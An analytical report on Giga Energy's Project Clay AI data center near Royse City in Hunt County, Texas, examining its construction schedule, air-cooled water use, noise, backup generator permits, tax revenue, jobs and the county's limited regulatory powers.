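Fifteen months is also the low end of the industry average of "15-18+ months" in *Shovel-ready to rack-ready in 9 months* (Sandhu, 2026). But conventional builders also overlap some steps, often ordering transformers and generators before the foundations are ready, so Giga's advantage over a well-run conventional project is probably less than six months.

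Factory work also reduces the number of skilled workers Giga has to find in Hunt County. O'Neal estimates that a conventional 40 MW project needs 400 to 500 electricians on site and that Giga needs 30 to 40. At the same ratios, a 60 MW project would need 600 to 750 electricians with conventional construction and 45 to 60 with Giga's method. Giga's range is consistent with its promise to residents that no more than 100 workers will be on site at once.

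Giga describes this saving in several ways, some more believable than others. O'Neal claims it cuts electrical, mechanical and plumbing work on site by up to 90 percent, which matches the figures for electricians. Giga Energy also tells communities that 90 percent of "the construction process" happens in its factories, which is harder to accept because the site also needs grading, a concrete slab, new power lines and a 100,000-square-foot building.

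Giga's factories may help most with parts that are in short supply. Sandhu writes that transformers, switchboards and chillers regularly take more than 50 weeks to arrive from established manufacturers. A builder who ordered them when grading began in July 2026 would still be waiting in summer 2027. Giga makes its own transformers and switchboards. Giga Energy's *American factories for AI energy infrastructure* lists transformers of up to 5 MVA among the Houston factory's products, so the 3.6 MVA model is within its range. At the factory's initial rate of about 1,000 a year, the 28 transformers for seven blocks would take about ten days to make.

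### What it can't speed up

A 60 MW site also needs equipment that the Houston factory can't make. A transformer that supplies the whole campus from the transmission grid would have to be more than ten times as large as the factory's biggest model. If Farmers Electric needs a new one for its substation, it will have to come from another factory or from existing stock. Giga probably also buys the diesel engines, battery cells and compressors for its modules from other companies, and a shortage of any of them could delay an otherwise finished module.

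The grid connection is the biggest risk outside Giga's control. Giga can pay for the dedicated lines and upgrades, but Farmers or its supplier has to approve the design and schedule any work on its own network. Without the connection, even a finished data center can't open on time, because its generators are only for backup.

Giga also can't control how long agencies take to issue permits. It can build modules while it waits, which saves time if the permits are granted but leaves it with expensive equipment it can't use at that site if they aren't. Giga says it finished its environmental studies before breaking ground at BT Gateway, so this risk may be smaller there than at many sites.

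Factory-built modules make testing faster, but a lot of it still has to happen on site. Giga can check that a battery unit works while it is still in Houston or Long Beach, but it has to be in Hunt County to cut the grid supply to a whole block and confirm that the batteries, generators and cooling respond correctly together. To prove that 4N/3 works, testers would also have to switch off each block's four trains in turn, which means 28 tests if there are seven blocks.

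Giga's pages give conflicting accounts of who does the commissioning, the industry's term for final testing. O'Neal says it is "internal", but Giga Energy lists third-party commissioning as something its customers still get from outside. An independent tester would be more reassuring for the tenant and its lenders, but Giga would have to fit around another company's schedule.

### Making sense of the dates

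Giga and the state record give different dates and durations for the project, but most of them are compatible if they refer to separate milestones.

| Date or duration | Where it appears | What it probably refers to |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Giga's announcement and community page | Start of grading |
| 1 August 2026 | State record for BT Gateway | Start of work on the building |
| 12 February 2027 | State record for BT Gateway | Completion of the building |
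| Less than eight months | Giga's announcement | Grading until the site has power |
| Nine months | Giga's marketing | Design until the site has power |
| Spring 2027 | Giga's announcement | Giga hands the site to the tenant |
| Mid-2027 | Giga's community page | The tenant's computers are running |

The eight-month and nine-month figures may well describe the same schedule. Giga's standard nine-month plan starts with a month of design before any work on the land, which leaves eight months from grading to power. If grading began on 1 July 2026, the eight months would end on 1 March 2027.

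The two dates in the state record are 195 days, or about six and a half months, apart. Both are estimates from the June filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, before work began. A building can be complete before all its equipment works, so the February date fits a plan in which Giga finishes the building, connects the last modules and tests them in the following weeks.

The spring "ready for service" date is the most important one, because the tenant probably starts paying rent when it takes over the space. Spring ends about four months after 12 February, so Giga could finish the building quite late and still meet that date.

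Giga could also open the site in stages. Each 8.4 MW block has its own power trains, so the tenant could start installing computers in the first block while Giga finished the others. If the lease allows that, "ready for service" might mean one block is ready, or all of them. Mid-2027 would then be a reasonable date for the whole campus to be running.

### Has anyone built this fast?

xAI said it built the first phase of its Colossus data center in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days in 2024. But xAI moved into an empty factory and used gas turbines while it waited for more grid power, so it avoided two of the slowest parts of Giga's job.

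Abilene, Texas, is a better comparison, because the developer Crusoe built there on open land. Construction of a first phase of roughly 200 MW began in June 2024, and OpenAI, which uses the site, said Oracle began delivering the first Nvidia racks about 12 months later, in June 2025. Crusoe also had experienced help. Construction Digest names DPR Construction, Southland Industries and Rosendin among the companies working on its Texas projects. Project Clay is less than a third the size of that first phase, which should make it quicker to build, but the time needed for grid connection and testing doesn't shrink in proportion to a site's size.

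Two projects still under way show how much the starting point matters. On 1 December 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced its first in-house AI build, for a developer of advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reports that Hut 8 aims to finish in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after the announcement. That is faster than Giga's plan for a site more than three times as large, but Hut 8 already has the power connected.

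CleanSpark's schedule for its Georgia site is about twice as long as Giga's, though the site is nearly three times as large. CleanSpark (2026) announced the lease on 14 July 2026, the same month Giga started grading, and Davis Polk expects the first deliveries in the fourth quarter of 2027, 14 to 18 months later.

| Site | Starting point | Time | Result or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis | Existing factory | 4 months | Result |
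| Crusoe, Abilene (first racks) | Open land | 12 months | Result |
| Hut 8, 200 MW | Power already connected | 4–7 months | Target |
| CleanSpark, Georgia (first deliveries) | Lease announcement | 14–18 months | Target |
| Project Clay | Open land, grid upgrades needed | Under 8 months | Target |

Giga's best evidence from past projects is a 40 MW site that Sandhu says the company built in 60 days. He doesn't name the site or say what it runs. Most of Giga's earlier sites are probably Bitcoin mines, and if this one is too, it doesn't need most of the batteries, generators and spare power trains that Project Clay needs. The 60 days may also exclude time spent on the grid connection.

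Project Clay is the first GigaBase site, according to EnergyCapital HTX. Sandhu introduced the system on 14 July 2026, the same month that grading began in Hunt County, so the nine-month figure he advertised was a plan that no finished project had tested. First projects often run late because the builder encounters problems that it can prevent on later ones.

Factory construction is no longer unusual. Sandhu wrote in July that Giga had no competition in developing sites at this speed. By December, Vincent (2026), in *Beyond Modular*, described an industry-wide shift of work from the construction site to the factory, involving companies such as Fluidstack, Siemens, Nvidia and Vertiv. The method is sound enough for large companies to adopt, and Giga's lead may be smaller than it claims.

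According to Bacudo's report, Project Clay will take less than half the time of a traditional project. Whether that is right depends on what counts as traditional. Giga's pages give the industry average as both 15 and 18 months, and eight months is less than half of 18 but slightly more than half of 15. ECL, another developer of modular data centers, put the industry standard at 36 to 48 months when it announced a site near Houston in 2024.

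Eight months would therefore be exceptionally fast for a site built on open land, and Giga will probably miss that target by at least a few weeks. Spring is achievable if the grid upgrades are ready, since a late June date would give Giga nearly as long as Crusoe needed for its first racks in Abilene, but a delay into summer would not be surprising.

There is little independent evidence of progress so far. Giga says it broke ground in July, and the change of owner in the state record shows that it was still pursuing the project in the fall. The July copy of that record lists the status as "Project Registered", which means only that somebody had filed the paperwork. EconoTimes ran a picture of machines grading a site in Royse City with its report on the lease, but the picture is credited to TokenPost.ai and is probably AI-generated, so it isn't evidence that work is under way.

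If grading began in July, Giga's standard schedule would bring the first modules to Hunt County in December 2026 or January 2027. The schedule allows three months for installation, so if modules don't start arriving until February, the site is unlikely to have power before May.

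## Cooling water, noise and backup generators

Project Clay should need almost no local water for cooling, because Giga plans to blow the heat into the air instead of evaporating water. This method will use more electricity, especially on summer afternoons. Two dozen or more large chillers will also run outdoors day and night, so neighbors have more reason to worry about noise than water. Giga promises to stay under the legal noise limit, but outside Texas cities that limit is 85 decibels, about as loud as a food blender.

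### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, suggests following that heat through the building to see where a data center consumes water. With standard GigaBase equipment and liquid-cooled racks, the route at Project Clay would be roughly this:

1. Coolant flows through a metal plate on each chip and picks up the heat.
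2. A heat exchanger passes the heat to a separate loop of water, without the two liquids mixing.
3. Pipes carry the warm water outside to a chiller.
4. Refrigerant in the chiller absorbs the heat, and a compressor squeezes the refrigerant until it is hotter than the outside air.
5. Fans blow air across coils of hot refrigerant, the heat leaves with the air, and the cooled water goes back to the pods.

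Giga Energy rates each chiller at 2 MW, which presumably refers to the heat it removes. At that rating, Project Clay would need about 23 chillers for 46 MW of IT load, or 30 for 60 MW, plus spares.

For the last step, an evaporative site instead sprays warm water through a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and takes the heat with it. The operator has to replace the evaporated water and regularly drain some of the rest because minerals build up in it.

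A data center with closed-loop cooling can still consume water, because the loop near the chips can be closed while a tower outside evaporates water. Meta's Indiana campus has closed-loop liquid cooling but will need 8 million gallons a day when complete, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). Giga's claim depends on the chillers being air-cooled.

The best Texas figure for evaporative cooling is 0.46 to 0.66 gallons per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity for cooling towers, from *Water Use Requirements for Data Centers in Texas* by COMPASS, a University of Texas research group. At that rate, a site running all year would use about 240 million to 350 million gallons with 60 MW of IT load, or 185 million to 265 million with 46 MW. The University of Houston's *Thirsty Data* estimates water use for a 1.2-gigawatt site with water-cooled chillers. Scaled down to 60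 MW, its estimate is similar, at 245 million to 380 million gallons a year.

Giga exaggerates when it calls its cooling "unique". COMPASS reports that the industry is phasing out cooling towers because of water concerns, and the data center company QTS says its closed-loop site in Fort Worth uses less water than five households, according to KERA News' *Data centers require substantial water, energy. Sustainable practices, technology can lessen impact* (2026).

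### Will it use only as much water as two homes?

Masanet assumes that an average US home uses 138 gallons a day indoors, so two homes use about 100,000 gallons a year. If Project Clay's 24 permanent staff each work five days a week, about 17 will be there on an average day. That amount of water would give each of them about 16 gallons a day, which is reasonable for toilets, sinks and coffee.

It leaves very little for anything else. The tenant may send its own technicians, and the landscaping Giga Energy has promised may need watering in a Texas summer. The company tells residents that "most" of the water is for employees but doesn't say what the rest is for.

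Humidifiers could use more water. Data centers sometimes add moisture to the air to prevent static electricity, and Masanet notes that even halls with liquid-cooled racks often need this. COMPASS gives 0.0053 gallons per kilowatt-hour as an example of low water use with air-cooled equipment. At 60 MW of IT load, that would be 2.8 million gallons a year, or as much as 55 homes use. COMPASS's range for dry cooling starts at zero, so the data center could use as little water as two homes, but only if Giga adds almost no moisture to the air. Even as much water as 55 homes use would be about 1 percent of what cooling towers would use.

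The cooling loop needs an initial fill of water, separate from daily use. Masanet calculates that filling the chilled-water loop of a data center with 100 MW of IT load takes as much water as three to eight homes use indoors in a year. Scaled to 60 MW, that is roughly 75,000 to 240,000 gallons. Another Texas developer expects to need 165,000 gallons for its closed loop, according to The Graham Leader's *New details emerge regarding proposed data center*.

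Giga Energy says it trucks the coolant in from its factory, so even the first fill takes no local water. At about 6,000 gallons per tanker, that fill would take 13 to 40 truckloads, which is feasible. Operators occasionally flush and refill these loops to remove contaminants, and Giga doesn't say where that water would come from.

Giga's comparison with two homes leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the site's electricity. COMPASS puts this water use at 0.2 to 1.1 gallons per kilowatt-hour for natural gas and almost nothing for wind and solar. If the site drew a constant 60 MW, all from gas plants, those plants would consume about 105 million to 580 million gallons a year, at least a thousand times as much as two homes.

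The true figure depends on which power plants increase their output to supply Project Clay. Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, argue that researchers should look at those plants instead of the grid's average mix. Wind and solar farms usually produce whatever the weather allows, so gas plants will often supply the extra power. Most of the water will therefore come from wherever those plants are rather than from Hunt County's water supply.

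### The electricity cost of saving water

Evaporation reduces the work that compressors have to do, so a site without it needs more power. COMPASS estimates that a data center with cooling towers draws a total of 1.1 to 1.35 times its IT load. The range is 1.3 to 1.6 for heat pumps, the closest match in its tables to Giga's chillers. That is about 18 percent more electricity at either end of the range.

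The table applies the low end of each range to 46 MW of IT load, which gives a 60 MW site with chillers. It assumes gas plants supply all the power and use 0.65 gallons per kilowatt-hour, the middle of COMPASS's range.

| | Cooling towers | Air-cooled chillers |
|---|---|---|
| Average site load | 51 MW | 60 MW |
| Water used on site each year | 225 million gallons | 0.1 million gallons (Giga's claim) |
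| Water used at power plants each year | 290 million gallons | 340 million gallons |
| Total water | 515 million gallons | 340 million gallons |

On these assumptions, Giga's design saves about a third of the total water but uses an extra 82,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. At $50 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $4 million a year. The tenant very probably pays for electricity, so it would bear most of the cost of a design that helps Giga gain the neighbors' support. But it would also avoid buying and treating 225 million gallons of water.

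Alston and colleagues modeled data centers in Michigan and found that air cooling nearly halved total water use compared with evaporative cooling, but raised water use at power plants by about a third. Both effects were larger than in the Texas estimate. Michigan has a cooler climate and different power plants, so their result supports the direction of the Texas estimate more than its size.

COMPASS's range for heat pumps is further evidence that 60 MW is the facility load. If 60 MW were the IT load, even the low end of that range would put the site above the 75 MW threshold.

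A chiller uses the most power when the outside air is hottest, so yearly averages understate its peak demand. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* reports that evaporative cooling commonly needs 25 to 35 percent less power than dry cooling at the summer peak. If Project Clay's cooling drew 10 MW on an August afternoon, an evaporative system would need 6.5 to 7.5 MW. The 2.5 to 3.5 MW saved could run about 18 to 25 more of Nvidia's GB300 racks.

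Fans add to the summer peak. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) explains that a fan's power use typically rises with the cube of its speed, so running it 20 percent faster takes about 73 percent more power.

Newer chips may reduce the penalty. Masanet writes that if racks can run on coolant at 45°C (113°F), outside air of up to 40°C (104°F) can cool them without a compressor. Hunt County is cooler than that nearly all year. But Giga's standard design includes compressors, and the company hasn't said how warm its water will be or whether the compressors can switch off in mild weather.

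### How loud will it be?

The noise outside will come mainly from the chillers, and generators will add to it during tests and power cuts. Giga tells residents that its main source of sound is small fans "like those in an air conditioner". That comparison may be fair for one fan, but 30 identical chillers together are about 15 decibels louder than one. People usually hear a 10-decibel increase as a doubling of loudness.

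Giga plans to angle the fans upward and build a permanent sound wall. Both should help, though most air-cooled chillers already blow upward. A wall works best when it blocks the straight line between the machine and the listener. It blocks less of a low hum, because long sound waves bend over the top. Giga hasn't published the wall's height or the noise level it expects at the property line.

The site also has limited room to set machines back from its boundary. If its 30 acres form a square, each side is about 1,140 feet long, so no machine can be more than about 570 feet from the boundary.

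Giga says the campus will stay "under legal noise limits". BT Gateway's address is on a county road, so the site is probably outside any city. The only numerical limit there would be the state's. Texas law presumes that a noise is unreasonable if it exceeds 85 decibels after an officer or magistrate has warned whoever is making it. Counties can't set a stricter limit, according to The Texas Tribune.

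A Bitcoin mine near Granbury, southwest of Fort Worth, shows how much noise that limit permits. The mine uses 300 MW, five times as much as Project Clay, according to The Texas Tribune's *Power plant expansion tied to Bitcoin mining faces backlash* (2024). Its owner, Mara, keeps nearly 60,000 computers in containers, the closest less than 100 yards from mobile homes.

In October 2024, a county-funded study measured about 60 decibels close to the mine and 35 to 53 decibels in neighborhoods within a mile. The county's contractor couldn't confirm that the mine was running normally at the time, so these readings may be too low. Residents measured just under 85 decibels with their own meters. A level of 60 decibels is far below the legal limit of 85, which is about 300 times as intense. Residents still reported lost sleep, headaches and vertigo.

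Granbury's cooling differs from Giga's in ways that should make Project Clay quieter. The Granbury mine originally relied on thousands of fans blowing air directly over its computers. Mara has since replaced 67 percent of the fans with immersion cooling, which submerges the computers in liquid, and extended a 24-foot sound wall, but residents told The Texas Tribune that the changes had done little. At Project Clay, liquid will carry most of the heat from the start, and the pods' fans will probably be inside the building. The chillers will still have to push enough air past their coils to remove all the heat.

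People living near a much smaller Giga site, a 17 MW data center in Brazoria County, south of Houston, have complained of a constant hum like a giant washing machine, according to Hoodline's *Brazoria Revolts As Data Center Hum Gets Too Loud* (2026). Giga said that the site complied with local rules, and that it had ordered a sound study and was designing more walls.

Willis (2026) interviewed a couple who live about 600 feet from a six-acre data center in the same county, and they compared the sound to sitting on a runway (*As data centers grow, pushback continues in rural towns across Southeast Texas*). Willis doesn't name the owner, but the site is very probably Giga's, which Data Center Map's *Project Brazoria* lists as 17 MW on six acres.

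The Brazoria site doesn't appear to use GigaBase, so Project Clay may well be quieter per megawatt, but it will also have about three and a half times the power. This time, Giga has planned the wall before opening instead of adding walls after neighbors complained.

Neighbors who can't rely on the 85-decibel limit can sue. More than two dozen Granbury residents sued, alleging that the crypto mine was a private nuisance, according to Hoodline's *Granbury Neighbors Wage Noise War With Roaring Crypto Mine* (2026). Governor Abbott recommended noise standards for data centers in June 2026, so state rules could also tighten.

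### The generators and their permit

Giga says its permit limits the backup generators to 100 hours a year and that it expects to run them for fewer than 20, mostly for testing and maintenance. It hasn't published the permit number, the number of engines or their emission limits. At one diesel engine per power train, the site would have 24 engines with six blocks or 28 with seven.

The 100-hour limit may apply only to testing and maintenance. Federal rules allow emergency engines to run up to 100 hours a year for those purposes and set no cap on running them during emergencies. If Giga's permit follows those rules, a four-day blackout wouldn't count toward the limit.

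If the 20 hours apply to each engine and Giga tests 28 engines one at a time, neighbors could hear a generator for up to 560 hours a year. Testing them together would take at most 20 hours a year but would be much louder.

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. The federal standard for large emergency diesel engines allows 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour. Engines that just met the standard would emit about 42 tons of these pollutants while supplying 60 MW for 100 hours (6 million kilowatt-hours), or about 8 tons over 20 hours.

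Those amounts are small enough that Giga probably has what Texas calls a minor permit. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* found that at least 38 Texas data centers had received such permits since 2024. Together, the permits cover more than 2,100 diesel generators and allow nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxide emissions a year, or about 1.2 tons per engine. At that rate, a permit for 28 engines would allow about 33 tons a year.

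Minor permits don't require public notice, a comment period or an environmental study. Former regulators told Floodlight that the state designed these permits for small polluters and a few backup generators, not for dozens of engines at one site. More than half of the data centers Floodlight identified estimated their emissions at just below the level that triggers a fuller review, including one near San Antonio that estimated 99.8 tons against a threshold of 100.

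The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality told Floodlight that it approves only permits that comply with state and federal rules. Its permit file for BT Gateway should give the engine count, the emission limits and what the 100 hours cover.

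## Tax revenue, jobs and the county's limited powers

Giga's promise of $7.2 million a year in local tax is believable, but Hunt County's government will get only part of it. Most of the money for school operations will in effect benefit the state. Giga also seems to have left the tenant's computers out of that figure, and they could bring in more tax than the rest of the site.

The state is probably giving up a larger sum. Texas exempts qualifying data centers from its sales tax, and the exemption on the tenant's first set of chips alone is probably worth more than ten years of the promised local tax. The state's register of exempt sites also lists the likely tenant, The Constant Company, the business behind the cloud provider Vultr.

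### Checking the $7.2 million

The $7.2 million is exactly 1.875 percent of $384 million, the estimated cost in the state record for BT Gateway. Giga probably multiplied that cost by the site's combined local property tax rate. It hasn't published the rate, but 1.875 percent is within the normal range for land outside the cities around Dallas.

Giga Energy tells residents that the $7.2 million is "for Hunt County", but the county government alone couldn't collect that much. The Texas constitution caps a county's general property tax at 0.8 percent of a property's value, or 1.25 percent with every extra road and flood-control tax that voters can approve. On $384 million, the county could collect at most $4.8 million, and few counties charge close to that rate. Govly's *Commissioners Court Regular Session 07/14/2026* (2026), a summary of the meeting where Giga presented the project, describes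 the full $7.2 million as "annual county tax revenue".

Giga calls the figure an average, so it should allow for falling values. Texas taxes property on its value each 1 January, and electrical and cooling equipment loses value as it ages. If three-quarters of the $384 million is equipment whose value falls steadily to a fifth of its cost over ten years, and the rest holds its value, the tax would average about $5 million a year.

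The tenant's servers could more than make up the difference, because Texas taxes business equipment as well as buildings. The last row of the table adds $2 billion of servers, assuming they lose all their value evenly over six years and the tenant doesn't replace them.

| Taxable property | Average value over ten years | Average yearly tax at 1.875% |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost, with no fall in value | $384 million | $7.2 million |
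| The same property, with aging equipment | $269 million | $5.0 million |
| Aging property plus the tenant's servers | $869 million | $16.3 million |

Giga probably left the servers out of its $7.2 million estimate. It won't own them, and it was already quoting that figure in July, four months before it announced a tenant. Local governments may therefore collect more than Giga promises, but most of the extra would come early. On the same assumptions, the site's tax bill would fall from up to $45 million in its first full year to less than $5 million by the seventh. A county that built the first year's revenue into its budget would have to make deep cuts later.

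The state record lists the building's completion date as February 2027, so it will be incomplete on 1 January that year. The first full valuation will be in January 2028, and owners normally have until the end of January 2029 to pay the resulting tax bill.

Giga is unlikely to have a county tax abatement, which is a temporary cut in property tax. Govly's *Commissioners Court Regular Session 05/12/2026* (2026) describes a county policy of offering no tax incentives to data centers or solar farms, and there is no sign of an exception for Giga.

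### Who receives the money

Schools usually take the largest share of a Texas property tax bill. The rates below are illustrative but typical of a fast-growing school district outside a city, and they add up to 1.875 percent.

| Tax | Illustrative rate | Share of $7.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| School operations | 0.75% | $2.9 million |
| School debt | 0.5% | $1.9 million |
| County, hospital district and emergency services | 0.625% | $2.4 million |

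The $2.9 million for school operations would do little for local classrooms. Texas sets a funding allotment for each district, based mainly on the number and needs of its students, and adds state money to what the district raises itself to reach that amount. When a data center adds to local revenue, the state pays less. If a district raises more than its allotment, it has to give up most of the surplus through a system called recapture. Districts can keep all the revenue from a small part of their tax rate, so they gain a little, but most of the benefit goes to the state budget.

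The district generally keeps the taxes it collects to repay school debt, however. A larger tax base lets it repay its bonds faster, borrow more for new buildings or lower the debt tax rate for everyone.

Giga therefore exaggerates when it tells residents that all the revenue "will go right back into the community". At these rates, about $4.3 million of the $7.2 million would clearly stay local.

Even a small share would matter to the county government. In May, commissioners discussed uncertain revenue and possible department cuts. In July, they dissolved the county road crew and moved its staff and equipment to the precincts, a change they expected to save about $331,000. Even $1 million a year from the site would be about three times that amount.

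### The sales tax exemption and the likely tenant

Texas charges a 6.25 percent state sales tax on most goods. Data centers that meet certain minimums don't have to pay it on servers, electrical and cooling equipment, or electricity. Lawmakers added a second exemption for larger projects in 2015, according to The Texas Tribune.

| | Ordinary exemption | Large-project exemption | Project Clay |
|---|---|---|---|
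| Floor area | 100,000 square feet | 250,000 square feet | 100,000 square feet |
| Investment over five years | $200 million | $500 million | $384 million, plus the tenant's chips |
| New permanent jobs | 20 | 40 | 20 to 24 |
| Length of exemption | 10 years, or 15 with $250 million invested | 20 years | Probably 15 years |

Project Clay would qualify for the ordinary exemption, exactly meeting the minimum floor area and barely exceeding the minimum number of jobs. Giga very probably designed the project with these minimums in mind.

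The state has already registered a Giga site that is probably this one. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Data Centers in Texas* lists "Project Royse" among the ordinary exemptions, effective 14 September 2026. The owner is Giga AFM LLC, which Zabalist also lists as the owner of BT Gateway, and the occupant is The Constant Company, LLC, which does business as Vultr.

Vultr is very probably Project Clay's tenant, though the match isn't certain because the register gives no address. The name, owner and date all fit BT Gateway, and Vultr matches Giga's description of its tenant as a US company that rents out AI computing. However, *Powered Land* lists Project Royse at 40 MW, under a heading about sites that already have power. Data Center Map's *Project Lavon* lists another 40 MW Giga project at Lavon, near Royse City, so Giga AFM may own more than one site in the area.

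If Project Royse is Project Clay, its 40 MW may be the IT load and the announced 60 MW may be the facility load, as several other clues suggest.

The register also lists The Constant Company as the site's operator, though Giga says it will operate the campus itself. For this exemption, the operator is whoever controls access to the data center. Giga may run the power and cooling while Vultr controls the computer halls, in which case some of the permanent staff could work for Vultr.

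Most of the tax saving would go to the tenant. It will probably spend $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion on its first chips, so not paying the 6.25 percent tax would save it about $80 million to $150 million. By comparison, the local tax Giga has promised totals $72 million over ten years. The tenant would also save about $1.6 million a year in tax on electricity, at the $50 per megawatt-hour used earlier. A 15-year exemption would outlast the lease and cover a second set of chips.

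Local sales tax still applies, which could give local governments a large one-off payment. A local rate of 0.5 percent on $2 billion of chips would raise $10 million if the tax rules credit the purchase to the site rather than the seller's location.

The tenant might well have come to Hunt County without the exemption, because data center space was so scarce in 2026. That weakens the usual defense of the exemption, which is that without it data centers would go to the many other states that offer one and Texas would collect nothing.

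The exemption could also cost the state more than $3 billion by 2028, according to a news report quoted in the Gina Hinojosa campaign's *The Hill* (2026). The comptroller certified 59 data centers in the first part of 2026 and has no legal authority to decline, according to the campaign's *Texas Senate Hearing Reveals Abbott’s Power to Defend Data Center Madness* (2026). Governor Abbott, too, wants to repeal the exemption, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June. Lawmakers may therefore end it in 2027, and the wording of any repeal would determine whether sites already on the register could keep it.

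### Few permanent jobs

Giga promises 20 to 24 permanent jobs, or about one for every 2.5 to 3 MW. Based on the state record, Giga will spend $16 million on construction per job if it creates 24 jobs. Including $2 billion of chips, the total investment is about $100 million per job.

The lower figure is more dependable because the companies must create at least 20 full-time jobs in the county to qualify for the sales tax exemption. Those jobs must pay at least 120 percent of the county's average wage, and jobs moved from elsewhere in Texas don't count. The tenant has little reason to risk a tax saving of $80 million or more to avoid paying a few salaries. In July, Giga told county commissioners to expect about 20 jobs.

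Microsoft's Texas sites suggest that this level of staffing is normal. Microsoft claims more than 500 jobs in the state, according to the Texas Tribune. Site numbers in the comptroller's register suggest that it owns at least 17 data center buildings around San Antonio. That would be about 30 jobs per building, but the estimate is rough because some of those buildings may be unfinished and Microsoft also leases space elsewhere in Texas.

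The jobs should pay well. Giga puts average salaries at $116,000 to $180,000, while the median income for a whole household in the site's ZIP code is $118,105, according to Zabalist, which uses census data. But about 44,000 people live in that ZIP code, so even 24 jobs would be one for every 1,850 residents. Some of the jobs will probably go to specialists from Dallas or farther away.

The 300 construction jobs are temporary, and many will be short. Even if Giga kept its maximum of 100 workers on site throughout an eight-month build, the work would total only 67 years of full-time employment. Giga's factory method also moves much of the electrical work to Houston and Long Beach, which reduces traffic for neighbors but leaves less work for local electricians. Giga says it will "actively hire local contractors", without committing to a number.

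### What Hunt County did in 2026

Residents were objecting to data centers in Hunt County months before Giga presented its plans. On 25 March, the commissioners court, the county's governing board, held a special session on the subject. Govly's *Commissioners Court Special Session 03/25/2026* (2026) describes long public testimony about water, air quality, noise, light and wildlife, and a discussion of how little authority the county had.

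A week later, a resident of County Road 3508 started an online petition, *Reject the proposed AI/Data Center Plant in Hunt County*, which has about 800 signatures. It concerns a different site from Giga's. The resident was worried about local wells, electricity bills and the health of people and animals, and asked what the developer planned to do with another 178 acres it had acquired on the same road.

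On 14 April, after more testimony, the commissioners considered a letter asking state officials to pause data center projects until Texas had statewide rules and counties had some authority. They also discussed adopting a fire code modeled on neighboring Collin County's, according to Govly's *Commissioners Court Regular Session 04/14/2026* (2026). By May, they were planning to buy software and budget for inspections.

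A fire code is one of the few useful tools a Texas county can have. At a site like Giga's, it could cover the lithium-ion batteries, diesel tanks and fire truck access, but it can't keep a data center out. It may also have come too late for BT Gateway, since Giga planned to start grading in July.

The commissioners passed a resolution in June, and they passed more in July and August to support state bills on roads, development agreements, disclosure and public notice. In a development agreement, a builder accepts conditions on things such as noise or road repairs, which the county can then enforce as a contract. The resolutions record the county's position, but only the legislature can change the law.

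Giga presented its project to the commissioners on 14 July. Residents raised concerns about noise, water, property values and long-term effects, and were promised a town hall meeting. The commissioners did not vote on the project because they had no authority to approve or reject it. The state had registered the building three weeks earlier, and Giga had already begun grading or was about to, so residents were too late to influence whether it built there.

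Giga gave people more warning in Austin County, west of Houston, where it has proposed a 20 MW data center near Wallis. The Banner Press, a local newspaper, reports that Giga requested a public hearing there and that in April commissioners scheduled it for late May.

Belltown Power, which seems to have started BT Gateway, reportedly withdrew its proposal for a data center at Quinlan, in Hunt County. Its reasons aren't public, so it is unclear whether local opposition contributed.

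### Why the county couldn't simply refuse

A Texas county has only the powers the state gives it, and those rarely include zoning, the power to decide what people may build where. Cities have that power, so developers can avoid zoning by building in unincorporated areas. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), only 12 percent of existing Texas data centers are in such areas, but almost half of planned ones are. Zabalist cites a local post that places BT Gateway outside the city limits too.

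Some counties have tried to use other powers. Early in 2026, Hood County considered a moratorium on data centers, citing a section of the state's Local Government Code as its authority. State senator Paul Bettencourt and state representative Jared Patterson objected in a letter. According to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers*, they pointed to a 2025 law that regulates building moratoriums by cities and said it would have covered counties too if counties had that power. Their argument is reasonable, but they sponsored the law, and it isn't a court ruling. Hood County's commissioners rejected the moratorium.

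In May, commissioners in Hill County, south of Dallas, went further by approving a one-year moratorium on new data centers and energy storage, after hours of testimony against such projects. Several developers had approached the county in recent weeks, and commissioner Jim Holcomb said people feared for their water and quality of life, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026).

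The developer RCM Hill sued in federal court on 27 May for $100 million. It said it had contracts to buy more than 800 acres, that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers", and that the moratorium could stop it from meeting the state's requirements for a grid connection. Goldenstein reports in The Texas Tribune that the commissioners voted unanimously in early June to repeal the moratorium. They replaced it with a checklist for developers.

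Shane Brassell, who leads the commissioners court as Hill County's judge, still called the moratorium a success. He said some of the less honest developers had left during the pause and the county had gained time to write the checklist. He also thinks the checklist is on firmer legal ground because it relies on existing state laws.

The repeal came before any ruling on the moratorium, so the case didn't settle whether a county can impose one. But it showed that a county that tries could face a $100 million claim, about 300 times what Hunt County expected to save by dissolving its road crew. Even a county with a good legal argument might not want to take that risk. *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) reports that other communities in the region face legal challenges too.

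A moratorium in Hunt County might not have stopped Giga. The county would have had to adopt it before Giga started work, defend it in court, and then find a lawful reason to refuse a permit once it ended.

### The case for and against the project

Giga's best argument is that Project Clay would bring in a lot of tax while adding little demand for local services. It occupies 30 acres and adds no houses, and its 24 staff would bring few extra children into the schools. If the land was farmland, its property tax was probably a few hundred dollars a year at most, because Texas values farmland by what it can produce. The new tax revenue would be significant even at $5 million a year, though Brent Whitehead, Giga's president, exaggerated when he told Bacudo that the county was "gaining an economic engine", given how few jobs the project would create.

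Opponents' best argument is that the people closest to the site will live with any noise and their homes may lose value, while the tax money is spread across the whole county and the state. These residents also had no vote on the project, directly or through their commissioners.

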